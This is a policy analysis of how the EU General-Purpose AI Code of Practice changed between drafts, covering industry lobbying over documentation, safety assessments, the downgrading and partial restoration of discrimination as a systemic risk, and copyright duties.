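- Before release, providers had to obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments" unless the model was sufficiently safe. Article 55 requires evaluation but not by outsiders, and recital 114 allows for internal or external testing. The chairs had closed a choice that the Act left open.
- The rules on incidents extended to near-misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. Article 55 mentions only serious incidents.
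- Larger signatories "shall share tools and best practices" for evaluation with others, including other model providers, where this was necessary to deal with systemic risk. The recitals encourage cooperation, but Article 55 does not oblige a company to help its competitors.
- Providers had to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model from the market. Article 53 sets no period. Article 54 has a ten-year period for the EU representatives of foreign providers, but it starts when the model comes onto the market, which may be years earlier.

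These measures may still be good safety policy. A near-miss, for example, can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But that is a reason to change the Act or make the measures optional, and eco was right that whether a measure is good policy is a separate question from whether the Act requires it.

### Trade secrets

In their joint paper, the providers said the second draft's documentation rules went "far beyond the legal text" and would expose trade secrets. They objected to disclosing a model's exact number of parameters (its adjustable values) and proposed broad ranges instead. They also wanted to replace the description of all tests and results with a general statement.

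Industry critics were wrong about what the law requires on parameters. Annex XI of the Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, includes "the architecture and number of parameters", along with the number of data points used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A code that accepted bands for the parameter count would have required less than the Act does.

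The providers had a stronger objection to the item on the computing power needed to run a finished model. Annex XI covers the computing used to train a model, so this item did go further than the Act. *Key Considerations* also objected to describing where a model's architecture "departs from standard architecture". That item has a stronger legal basis, since the Act requires a description of the architecture, but the commercial worry is easy to understand because rivals would want to know about those departures.

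The harm disclosure could do depends on who gets the information. The Act's confidentiality rules bind officials, and the third draft also required them to ask for specific items and state the legal basis and purpose of the request. IAPP reported that the final text kept the requirement to state a legal basis. eco was more concerned about downstream providers, who may also be competitors and who receive the information meant for them without a formal request from an authority.

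The complaint is most convincing when it concerns information that providers must publish. The Central and Eastern European associations objected that the public summary of training data would have to list the most-crawled websites, exact collection dates and the size of each data category. Recital 107 partly supports them, because it calls for a summary that is comprehensive "instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. But the AI Office wrote the template for that summary, so the chairs could not have fixed the problem by changing the code.

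### Safety rules and paperwork

Google called the safety requirements in the second draft "legally and technically unsound" in its summary, which gives few examples. The joint paper has many. The providers objected to repeating evaluations every six months whether or not a model had changed. They said that a rule requiring companies to store model weights (a trained model's parameters) on dedicated devices specified a method instead of a security goal. They called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line" because it could make a model less secure. Many of these complaints reflected a practical concern that the specialists who write the reports are often the people who would otherwise be doing the safety work.

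The chairs accepted much of this criticism. In their notes to the third draft, they wrote that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", feared too much paperwork for too little gain. They therefore removed the assessment of whether a company was adhering to its own safety framework. The providers had also asked for yearly assessments instead of six-monthly ones, and the third draft set a 12-month interval for reviewing the framework. By the preference-attainment formula, the text moved the full six months towards the providers' position, although they would have preferred to delete the commitment altogether.

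This change is better evidence of influence than most of the disputes offer, because the chairs gave the providers' concerns as a reason for it. It is also how a consultation is meant to work, since the companies gave reasons and the chairs explained what they had changed. The providers may not have needed their private workshops to get this result, because they could have made the same points in writing.

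The chairs also dropped the key performance indicators, the measurable targets attached to each commitment. Google had warned that these would create perverse incentives. The chairs recorded a similar argument in their notes, that companies could satisfy some indicators without improving safety. They did not attribute it to providers, and other participants may have raised it too.

Several of the remaining objections to the third draft were overstated. eco said that requiring evaluators to hold a PhD would be hard on small firms, but several members of each evaluation team had to meet at least one of three criteria, and three years of relevant work was enough. eco also called a five-day deadline for the framework assessment impractical. That deadline is for passing the assessment to the company's own supervisory body, and the five business days start when the assessment is complete.

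*Key Considerations* gives a stronger example. The third draft required a separate assessment for each new model within four weeks of the provider notifying the AI Office that the model would fall into the systemic-risk class. Most models would still be in training then, so the assessment would be incomplete, and the Model Report would later repeat much of it. The draft did limit the burden by asking only for results and plans that were already available.

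### Firms that only adapt a model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, training it further on their own data to do a particular job better. A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself under the Act, which does not specify how large the modification must be. In the open letter, the associations called for urgent action on this uncertainty. eco feared that the rules could cover a large share of companies and argued that fine-tuning should not generally count as a substantial modification. Google made a similar point on behalf of car makers, banks and drug companies, which already have their own product rules.

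The code could not settle who counts as a provider, because that depends on the Act. The third draft stated that a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification, as recital 109 provides, and the chairs left the rest to guidelines from the AI Office. Jones Day dates those guidelines to 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text. Under their indicative threshold, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than an ordinary company would use for fine-tuning.

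The associations thus largely got what they wanted on this point. Large American companies had asked for it too, but so had bodies representing European firms, and the recital already pointed towards proportionate treatment. There is no good reason to credit Big Tech in particular with the result.

On other matters, smaller European firms and large providers had different interests. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model needs information about it, so it may save money if the provider pays to document the model. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit that works with start-ups and small businesses, welcomed the third draft in *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*. In the earlier debate on the Act, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* opposed Big Tech's wish to keep general-purpose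 AI out of the law. The alliance represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, many of which depend on AI services from a handful of companies.

Other groups focused more on their own costs. ACT, The App Association, asked for duties scaled to a company's size, with tools that small firms could easily use. The European Tech Alliance wanted lower compliance costs and rules that promote fair competition, according to Agence Europe's *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Allied for Startups signed both the open letter and the May statement alongside much larger interests. European start-ups did not have a single position on the code.

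### What compliance would cost

None of the industry papers gives a figure for the cost of following the code, and there appears to be no published estimate. The closest to one is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which predates the final Act. It covers Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed version of the rules for general-purpose AI models, which the non-profit considered the strictest then under negotiation.

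The Future Society added up the cost of internal tests, outside tests, and documentation with a quality management system. For internal tests, it assumed five extra staff working for three months on San Francisco salaries, and longer for larger models. It then compared the total with the investment needed to build the model:

| Computing power used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost as a share |
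|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

That is about €0.8 million for the smallest model and €1.4 million for the largest. Documentation and quality management account for €360,000 in each case, which is why the share falls so sharply as models grow.

The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it described its own calculations as back-of-the-envelope. It counted the full price of the chips as investment in one model, although a company can reuse them for the next, and this makes compliance look like a smaller share of the investment. The estimate also leaves out the cost of a delayed launch or a lost trade secret, as well as security and copyright measures in the code. But even if the true cost at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations were ten times the estimate,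 it would be about 4 per cent of the investment. Money alone is therefore unlikely to be why the largest providers objected. Delay, disclosure and legal risk are more plausible reasons, though their costs are harder to estimate.

### What industry had gained by July

German industry was fairly positive on the day the final text came out. Bitkom (2025), which had signed the open letter, said the code was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still criticised vague testing duties and bureaucracy. CCIA Europe was harsher in its statement of 10 July 2025, conceding that the safety measures were clearer but calling the burden on providers disproportionate.

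| What industry bodies asked for in spring 2025 | What they had by the end of July |
|---|---|
| A simpler text | Twelve commitments instead of 18 |
| Fewer assessments | No separate commitment on adequacy assessments, but still a yearly review of the safety framework |
| Outside assessment as an option | A requirement with exceptions, which CCIA Europe still considered too prescriptive |
| No ten-year record-keeping | Ten years from a model's release, instead of from its withdrawal |
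| No copyright duties beyond the Act | Not granted, in CCIA Europe's view |
| Clarity for firms that fine-tune | A threshold in the Commission's guidelines |
| More time to comply | The same starting date, with leniency for signatories in the first year |

CCIA Europe said that the copyright section had "worsened" and listed complaint handling and requirements for search engines among the "new" measures. But the third draft already had a complaints mechanism and a passage on search engines, so at most the wording of these measures was new.

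The industry's complaint about time was better founded. Companies had 23 days between the final text and the start of the rules on 2 August. The guidelines came 15 days before that date and the template for the training summary only nine, according to the dates in Jones Day. A company launching a model in early August had very little time to prepare, although Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that enforcement was still a year away. The Act already provided for this delay, so the associations had not won it by lobbying over the code. Their requests in April and May for a substantial rewrite made an early final text less likely.

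CCIA Europe also claimed that signatories were "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". According to Wikipedia's article on the code, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed it. Few providers would have signed if the disadvantage were large.

Defenders of regulation often reply to such complaints that firms protest against rules and then comply. The list of signatories seems to support them, as does the fact that leading companies were already doing some of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford report, matched the third draft's safety measures with relevant passages from documents published by more than a dozen companies. If a company already runs a test, a rule requiring it adds little work. But the report does not assess whether those practices would satisfy the code, and signing the code is not the same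 as complying with it. The companies also signed a different text from the ones they had protested against, so their signatures show that they could accept the final version, but not that they would have accepted the second or third draft.

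## Large-scale discrimination: from a required risk to an optional one

The second draft of the code, from December 2024, required providers of the most capable models to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, for discrimination to be moved to a list of risks that providers need only consider, and the chairs moved it in March 2025. Critics of the code treat this as proof of the companies' influence, but the chairs partly reversed the change in July.

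### Two lists of risks

The code's safety rules start from a list of risks, and every later step depends on that list. A provider must assess every risk on the required list, even if it doubts that its model poses the risk, and must reduce any that prove unacceptable. For any other risk, the provider first decides whether its model poses that risk on a systemic scale. The same duties, including model evaluations, apply only if it decides that the model does.

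| Version | Heading | Wording | What the provider had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Types of systemic risks" | "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Selected Systemic Risks" | "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination" | Treat it as a systemic risk |
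| Third draft, March 2025 | "Other types of risks for potential consideration" | "risk to non-discrimination" | Select it only if foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | "Types of risks" | "non-discrimination", as an example | Take it into account, then decide whether it is systemic |

The chairs listed six systemic risks in the first draft, with discrimination last. Below the list they added that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", such as major accidents and large-scale invasions of privacy. In its response, the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, asked the drafters to broaden the discrimination item. It called the words "large-scale" unnecessary and pointed to evidence of "serious and potentially intractable bias" in current models.

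The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) kept "large-scale" but added two examples: the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and downstream products that inherit a model's discriminatory patterns. It also excluded intentional misuse, so the item would not have covered an employer who told a model to reject women. A separate list, headed "Additional risks for consideration", included invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. Signatories had to consider these risks but did not have to treat them as systemic.

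Accounts differ on when the code's two lists of risks appeared. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split to the second draft, while *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces a two-tier approach back to the first. Both accounts are defensible, because the first draft had one list and a permissive sentence about other risks, and the chairs turned that sentence into a list that providers had to consider in the second draft. This made the second draft stricter on privacy than the first. Discrimination is the only item that moved from the required list to the other one.

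In the third draft, which the European Commission published in March, the chairs moved large-scale discrimination from the list of required risks to an appendix of other risks. They kept the other four required risks: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A provider "shall additionally select" a risk from the appendix if it can reasonably foresee that its model will pose it as a systemic risk. The risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

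Critics usually called this measure "optional", which is slightly too strong, since a provider whose model met both conditions had to act. But in a note to the appendix, the chairs themselves wrote of "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", so companies could be expected to see the measure as a choice too. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that the chairs had also made risk tiers, the levels a company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, compulsory only for the four required risks.

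### The Google and Microsoft papers

Google and Microsoft made their request in confidential papers to EU member states. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers together with LobbyControl, both companies used the same wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the optional risks.

Two companies do not arrive at identical wording independently. One may have copied the other, or both may have used a trade association's text or a joint paper, such as the one several providers wrote about the second draft. The two campaign groups are therefore right that the companies coordinated. An official who received both papers should have counted them as one argument.

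The papers are much weaker evidence about the chairs, because Google and Microsoft sent them to governments and the investigation does not show that the chairs read them. The companies probably made the same point in their workshops or written comments, but there is no public record of that. The investigators do not claim that the chairs copied any of the companies' wording into the third draft. Even if the chairs read the argument and acted on it, they may have done so because they found it persuasive, wanted the companies' signatures, or already held the same view.

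The companies had access to the chairs, and the text changed to exactly what they had asked for. How likely it is that they influenced the change depends on how well other explanations account for it.

### Why the chairs moved it

The chairs gave two reasons in their notes to the third draft. They had "sharpened" the required list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered the omitted risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the Act's rules on AI systems (finished products) and the EU's laws on data protection and digital platforms. The code's critics reported a fuller version of this argument in order to rebut it. In that version, harm to people's rights arises more clearly in the finished product, so downstream providers are better placed to deal with it.

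This makes some sense for discrimination, because whether unequal treatment is illegal often depends on the decision in question. A German fluency test may be lawful for a translator's job but unlawful for a warehouse job. The provider of the underlying model does not know the job, the applicants or how much weight the recruiter gives to a score.

The argument about high-impact capabilities also has a basis in the Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to" those capabilities. Much weaker models also discriminate. In the second draft, the chairs had already traced discrimination to a model's "propensities" (its tendencies) but tied manipulation to high-impact capabilities.

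However, the chairs had reached the opposite conclusion three months earlier. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out the considerations used to choose the required risks, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess it. The chairs put discrimination on the list, so they must have thought it met these criteria well enough. The Act's definition did not change between December and March, but the chairs had received a new round of feedback, which included the companies' objections.

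The second draft contains one sign that legal doubts came first. In a box, the AI Office warned that all providers must interpret systemic risk in the same way, and that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The box does not mention discrimination, but it shows that officials had reservations about the lists before any company could respond to that draft. The chairs did not attribute the removal of discrimination to anyone, though in the same note they credited "stakeholder feedback" with a smaller change, the return of the name "loss of control".

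The chairs also seem to have wanted to stay close to what companies already did. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from 16 organisations and individuals to Commissioner Virkkunen, quotes the chairs' explainer on the third draft. Its stated aims included making compliance "as easy as possible" with a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". According to the letter, all but one of the company frameworks that the explainer cited failed to address human rights and child abuse material meaningfully. Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. If the chairs modelled their list on these frameworks, companies' existing practice shaped it, whether or not anyone lobbied for the change.

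The companies' objections probably helped move large-scale discrimination from the required risks to the optional ones. But the chairs had a legal argument and a practical one that did not depend on the lobbying papers, so the case that the companies influenced the change is weaker than the identical wording suggests.

### What the critics answered

People who had negotiated the Act objected within two weeks. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, wrote to Virkkunen that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They said this was never the intention of the December 2023 trilogue agreement on the Act. They warned that the most powerful models could contribute to discrimination, electoral manipulation or foreign interference, and urged Virkkunen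 to reject the code if necessary.

Corporate Europe Observatory describes the signatories as eight current and former members of Parliament, while the civil society letter also mentions the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states. If both sides of the negotiation signed, their account of what they had meant carries more weight. But officials and courts have to apply the adopted text. The phrase "entirely voluntary" also overstated what the third draft did.

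The adopted text of the AI Act gives the critics some support, since the legislators evidently thought that discrimination could be a systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that recital 110 explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of commitments for developers of advanced AI.

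The critics argued that a model's reach or large-scale effects can make a risk systemic, without any special link to high-impact capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which requires both that link and a significant impact. A more defensible reading is that discrimination becomes systemic when a model's advanced abilities lead organisations to trust it with decisions about large numbers of people. On that reading, the chairs could not rule discrimination out, but the Act did not oblige them to put it on the required list.

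The open letter's signatories made a convincing case that the model's provider should deal with discrimination. They argued that risks to fundamental rights depend on how a provider trains and fine-tunes its model, and that the Act requires the provider to assess systemic risks even if someone else must assess them too. A downstream provider can measure bias in its own product, but it usually cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain the model. The chairs already accepted that general-purpose models discriminate. One of them, Bengio, also edited the International AI Safety Report, which the letter quotes on new evidence of "more subtle forms of bias".

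"But what is foreseeable?" Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 asked the investigators about the third draft, adding that providers would decide. She was partly right. Providers had to document their selection of risks in the Model Report, so the AI Office could have challenged a poor decision. Evidence of bias in AI models is also so plentiful that few providers could have claimed not to foresee it. Providers had more room under the other condition, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, because the draft set no test for it.

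Some of the critics' statements overlap as much as the companies' papers did. Article 19, Pour Demain and the European Writers' Council all signed the open letter and supplied interviewees for the April investigation. Harris signed the letter too, as did Lazaro Cabrera's employer, and Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years. Their statements should therefore not count as independent confirmation of one another. The civil society groups, however, signed a single public letter, whereas Google and Microsoft presented shared wording in separate confidential papers.

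Not every company was happy with the required list after the change. The AI company Hugging Face repeated its concerns about the selected risks in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, and said that companies should be able to focus on "more immediate concerns". It had already criticised the selection in the first draft, when discrimination was still on the list, so it was not simply objecting to the removal.

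### What the final text restored

The chairs changed the procedure again in July. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, kept the same four required risks, now called "specified systemic risks". For everything else, a provider must now go through three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It bases this list on five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and takes account of incidents and of what is known about similar models.
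2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list, such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. "Discriminatory bias" is one of the possible sources.
3. It identifies which of these risks are systemic.

Non-discrimination is among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" in the first step. This improves on the third draft because a provider can no longer avoid the whole inquiry by saying it foresees no problem. A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk must develop scenarios, evaluate the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable, as it would for a cyber-attack. The chairs also expanded the possible sources of risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

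The final text did not put discrimination back on the required list. Its first "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk is still that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider may go through all three steps, conclude that discrimination lacks this characteristic, and run no further tests for it. The provider has to report on its risk assessment to the AI Office, which can disagree.

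The chairs responsible for the safety chapter favoured a narrow reading. In a July 2025 statement on a website run by vice-chair Alexander Zacherl, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They mainly worried that the rules might soon cover hundreds of models instead of the 5 to 15 providers they had in mind. If the Commission followed this advice, providers would find it easier to leave discrimination out.

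The open letter had asked for these risks to be in "the list of types of systemic risk". Risks to fundamental rights are now on a list of types, but not the one that automatically leads to an evaluation. The final text is closer to what Google and Microsoft wanted than the second draft was, and closer to what the parliamentarians and civil society groups wanted than the third. Protests by the parliamentarians and civil society groups may well have caused this partial reversal, but that is no better documented than the companies' influence in March. The chairs mentioned only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in their July statement.

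### Who would test a hiring tool for bias

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to thousands of employers. The tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, one with systemic risk, and it scores women lower than equally qualified men. As a downstream provider, the software company has no duties under the code, but it does have duties under the AI Act, which classes recruitment tools as high-risk systems and has separate rules for them. Those rules are the same under every version of the code. The versions differ on whether the model's provider must also look for the bias.

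Under the first draft, the provider of a general-purpose model would have had to assess it for large-scale illegal discrimination, which was a required risk. The second draft made this even clearer, because a CV-scoring tool built on the model fits both of its examples, automating high-stakes decisions and passing on a pattern from the underlying model. Before any customer built a product, the provider could have given the model thousands of pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex and compared the scores.

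Under the third draft, the provider could have argued that a much weaker model would show the same bias, so the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. If the AI Office had accepted this, only the software company would have had to look for the bias. Under the final text, the provider can still reach that conclusion, but it must examine the risk first. If the tool ran on a smaller model without systemic risk, no version of the code's safety rules would have required its provider to test for bias.

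The software company can also ask the model's provider about the model's limitations. Under the final transparency chapter, the provider normally has 14 days to answer and may protect its trade secrets. But if the provider has never tested the model for bias, it will have no results to share. Every company that builds a hiring tool on the model will then have to find any bias itself.

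## Copyright duties and the loss of public disclosure

An anonymous member of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted the copyright rules more than anything else in the code, and that their pushback on outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In the third draft, the chairs weakened or removed several duties that companies disliked. In the final text, they deleted one of these duties but gave others firmer wording than in any earlier draft.

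### What the law already required

Training a model usually involves copying works, and copying normally needs the rightsholder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Anyone may copy "lawfully accessible" works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out by expressly reserving the right. Rightsholders cannot opt out of mining for scientific research. The AI Act leaves these rules as they are. It requires providers to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs, but having a policy does not make copying legal, so a provider that follows the code's whole copyright chapter may still lose a court case.

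### How the wording changed

Providers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Site owners who want to keep crawlers out usually use robots.txt, a file that sets out which pages crawlers may visit. The table compares the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the copyright section of the third draft (which the European Commission published in March 2025), and the final text.

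| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from others | Undertake "a copyright due diligence" | "Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No measure |
| Lawful access | Make "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure" it | "Not circumvent" paywalls and similar barriers | "Not to circumvent" them |
| Piracy sites | Take "reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude" them | "Make reasonable efforts to exclude" them | "Exclude" them |
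| Infringing output | Make "best efforts to prevent" overfitting | "Make reasonable efforts to mitigate" the risk from memorisation | "Implement appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent" it |
| Summary of the copyright policy | Commit to "making publicly available" | "Encouraged to make publicly available" | "Encouraged to make publicly available" |
| Handling of opt-outs | Commit to "making public adequate information" | Help rightsholders obtain the information, "for example by making public" | Help them obtain it "by making public" |

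The second draft had a measure headed "Ensure lawful access to copyright-protected content", but its text already required only reasonable and proportionate efforts to do so. Critics who said the third draft replaced firm duties with mere efforts therefore partly misread the change.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wrote that a ban on infringing uses of a model had been replaced by a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The third draft kept the ban, exempting only open-source models. The chairs softened a separate measure on overfitting, which here means training a model so closely on particular works that it can reproduce them.

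The third draft did, however, drop mandatory public disclosure by changing a duty to publish into an encouragement. This was more than a simplification, although the European Commission said when it announced the draft that the copyright section contained the core measures of the second in a "simplified and clearer form".

### What the companies asked for

In a paper sent to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy, BusinessEurope, the confederation of European employers' federations, called copyright the "'make or break' chapter" because it touched "the heart of the data collection practices" behind the models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which quotes the paper, reports no specific amendment from it. The remark explains why companies cared so much about copyright, but nobody can match it to a change in the text.

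Microsoft's two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* was more precise, asking the chairs to remove the measures on third-party datasets and lawful access. Microsoft also wanted a narrower preamble because it thought the chairs were treating the Act's recitals as binding duties. An entry in the German lobby register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025. The entry also lists the file number of *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which confirms that Microsoft filed that paper too.

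In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google complained of "unworkable third-party opt-outs" and unclear due diligence requirements for datasets. It wanted both to be subject to "reasonable efforts" and the code to have no effect outside the EU. The first request was odd, because the second draft already required only reasonable and proportionate efforts on datasets. For opt-outs other than robots.txt, the draft required "best efforts" in proportion to a company's size.

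According to Corporate Europe Observatory, both companies argued that the measures on datasets and lawful access would "reverse the burden of proof". In an infringement case, the rightsholder normally has to show that the defendant copied the work. The companies objected that they would instead have to prove their compliance before anyone had accused them.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because the second draft left copyright law unchanged and so could not change the burden of proof in court. The draft also said that providers need not check datasets work by work. The Act itself requires a compliance policy, which a regulator can hardly judge without some record of what the company has done. The companies' complaint about the workload was stronger, since the draft would have required all but small firms to document their assessments of datasets and the steps they took to ensure lawful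 access.

Authors thought the burden of proof already fell on them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told the investigators that companies had taken authors' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". Her colleague Nina George said that without a title-by-title list of the works used, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. The companies' papers do not address the difficulty of proving copying without seeing the training data.

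### Checks on datasets collected by others

The companies gained most on third-party datasets. Under the second draft, a provider acquiring a private dataset would have asked the supplier for assurances about copyright and lawful access, then checked that they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, or the dataset was publicly available, the provider would have read its description and tested random samples. The third draft reduced this to finding out whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the supplier's website, and the final text contains no check on third-party datasets.

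LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, illustrates the difference between the versions. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta used LibGen to train Llama 3 and that the database contains at least two of the Observatory's own books. Suppose a provider downloads a copy of such a collection. Under the second draft, checking a small random sample would have revealed books still in copyright with no sign of permission. The third draft's question about robots.txt hardly applies to books that people uploaded. Under the final text, the provider breaks no commitment on datasets, although it may still be breaking copyright law. The law firm William Fry called the deletion of the dataset commitment a practical blind spot, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

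Companies had wanted this from the beginning. In its response to the first draft, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, asked the AI Office to limit copyright compliance to "training data under providers' control", according to its own summary (BSA, 2024). COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports, however, that the chair of the copyright group told the closing plenary he was considering the deletion because all categories of stakeholders had criticised the measure.

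That explains why the chairs changed the measure, but not why they deleted it. Rightsholders had criticised it as too weak, so they would have wanted it strengthened. Among the published positions, only those of Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance match the outcome. The deletion is therefore the best evidence of company influence in the copyright chapter, although Microsoft's paper went to a German ministry and does not prove what the company told the chairs.

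### Where civil society disagreed

Authors' organisations and digital rights groups wanted different things on copyright, though they often appear together as critics of the code. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and the rights of people who use copyrighted works, welcomed some of the changes that authors condemned.

The measure on lawful access is the clearest example. According to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), rightsholders, providers and civil society groups all questioned at a working group meeting whether the measure complied with the copyright directive. Rightsholders feared that a duty to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" would lower their protection, because the directive simply requires lawful access. COMMUNIA feared that the duty would raise it. In its view, a company arguably meets the directive's condition by not using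 illegal means to reach a work, but the draft required the company to actively establish that its access was lawful. COMMUNIA added that only the EU's Court of Justice can define "lawful access".

The chairs then replaced the measure with a ban on bypassing paywalls and similar barriers. Microsoft had asked them to remove the measure, but so had COMMUNIA, which does not sell AI models and objected on legal grounds. The chairs could have made the change even if Microsoft had not asked, so this is much weaker evidence of company influence than the deletion of the dataset checks.

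The groups divided in a similar way over infringing output. In the first draft, the chairs proposed that providers pass copyright duties on to downstream companies, including measures against output that resembles protected works. COMMUNIA warned that this would in effect require filters. A filter that blocks similar output can also block a parody, a quotation or an imitation of an artist's style, all of which may be legal. Providers also criticised the proposal, and the chairs dropped it in the second draft. COMMUNIA still wanted the remaining measures on output removed, because it read the Act's copyright duty as covering only what goes into a model.

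The chairs did not go that far. In the third draft they turned to memorisation, where a model stores training content closely enough to repeat it, but they later dropped the term because it is technical and has no legal definition. The final text requires safeguards against output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner". This wording meets COMMUNIA's concern about legal similarities, and the duty to implement safeguards is firmer than the third draft's call for reasonable efforts.

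Most rightsholders were far more hostile to the third draft. In a joint statement published by STM, they said that "no Code would be better" than that draft and objected to its repeated use of "reasonable efforts". Preferring no code makes sense if a weak one is likely to become the accepted measure of compliance, and because the Commission could have issued binding rules if the code had failed. Another statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), said the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to rightsholders. *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (Kroet, 2025) reports that fifteen rightsholder organisations had already attacked the second draft in January, so they were not simply defending that draft against later cuts.

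Others thought the rules still went too far. The economic think tank Bruegel argued in *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) that the third draft was "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". Anyone who sees the dispute as one between companies and civil society will therefore misjudge several of the changes.

### The duties that became stricter

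COMMUNIA and the rightsholders did agree about opt-outs. All three drafts required providers to obey robots.txt but to make only "best efforts" with other opt-out methods. The chairs defended this by saying robots.txt was the only international standard available. COMMUNIA replied in its *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the copyright directive requires opt-outs to be machine-readable, not to follow an international standard. Robots.txt also works badly for music and film because they are mostly distributed through other companies' platforms, and a songwriter, for example, cannot edit a streaming service's robots.txt file.

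In July the chairs removed "best efforts", and signatories now have to "identify and comply with" other appropriate protocols. Google had asked for a softer standard and the chairs had defended "best efforts" for months, so objections from rightsholders and COMMUNIA very probably led to the change. The chairs also added a condition that helps companies. A protocol that no standards organisation has adopted must be "technically implementable" as well as widely used and generally agreed, so a method that one publisher invents for itself will not qualify.

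The second draft's provision on piracy sites covered "widely known" ones, but the third draft's covered only those that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area had recognised as such. The Swedish anti-piracy group Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that companies could scrape every other pirate site. That overstates what the code could permit, since copyright law still applied, but the change did leave a gap because court cases take a long time and sites not yet recognised were not covered. The final text kept the narrower list but required companies to exclude the sites on it, rather than only make reasonable efforts to do so.

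Rättighetsalliansen also noticed that the third draft narrowed the complaints procedure. Under the second draft, rightsholders could complain about the unauthorised use of their works. Since the third, they can complain only that a signatory has broken its commitments under the chapter. A novelist whose book appears in a third-party dataset therefore has little basis for a complaint under the code, because it contains no commitment on such datasets. The final text did add a duty to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

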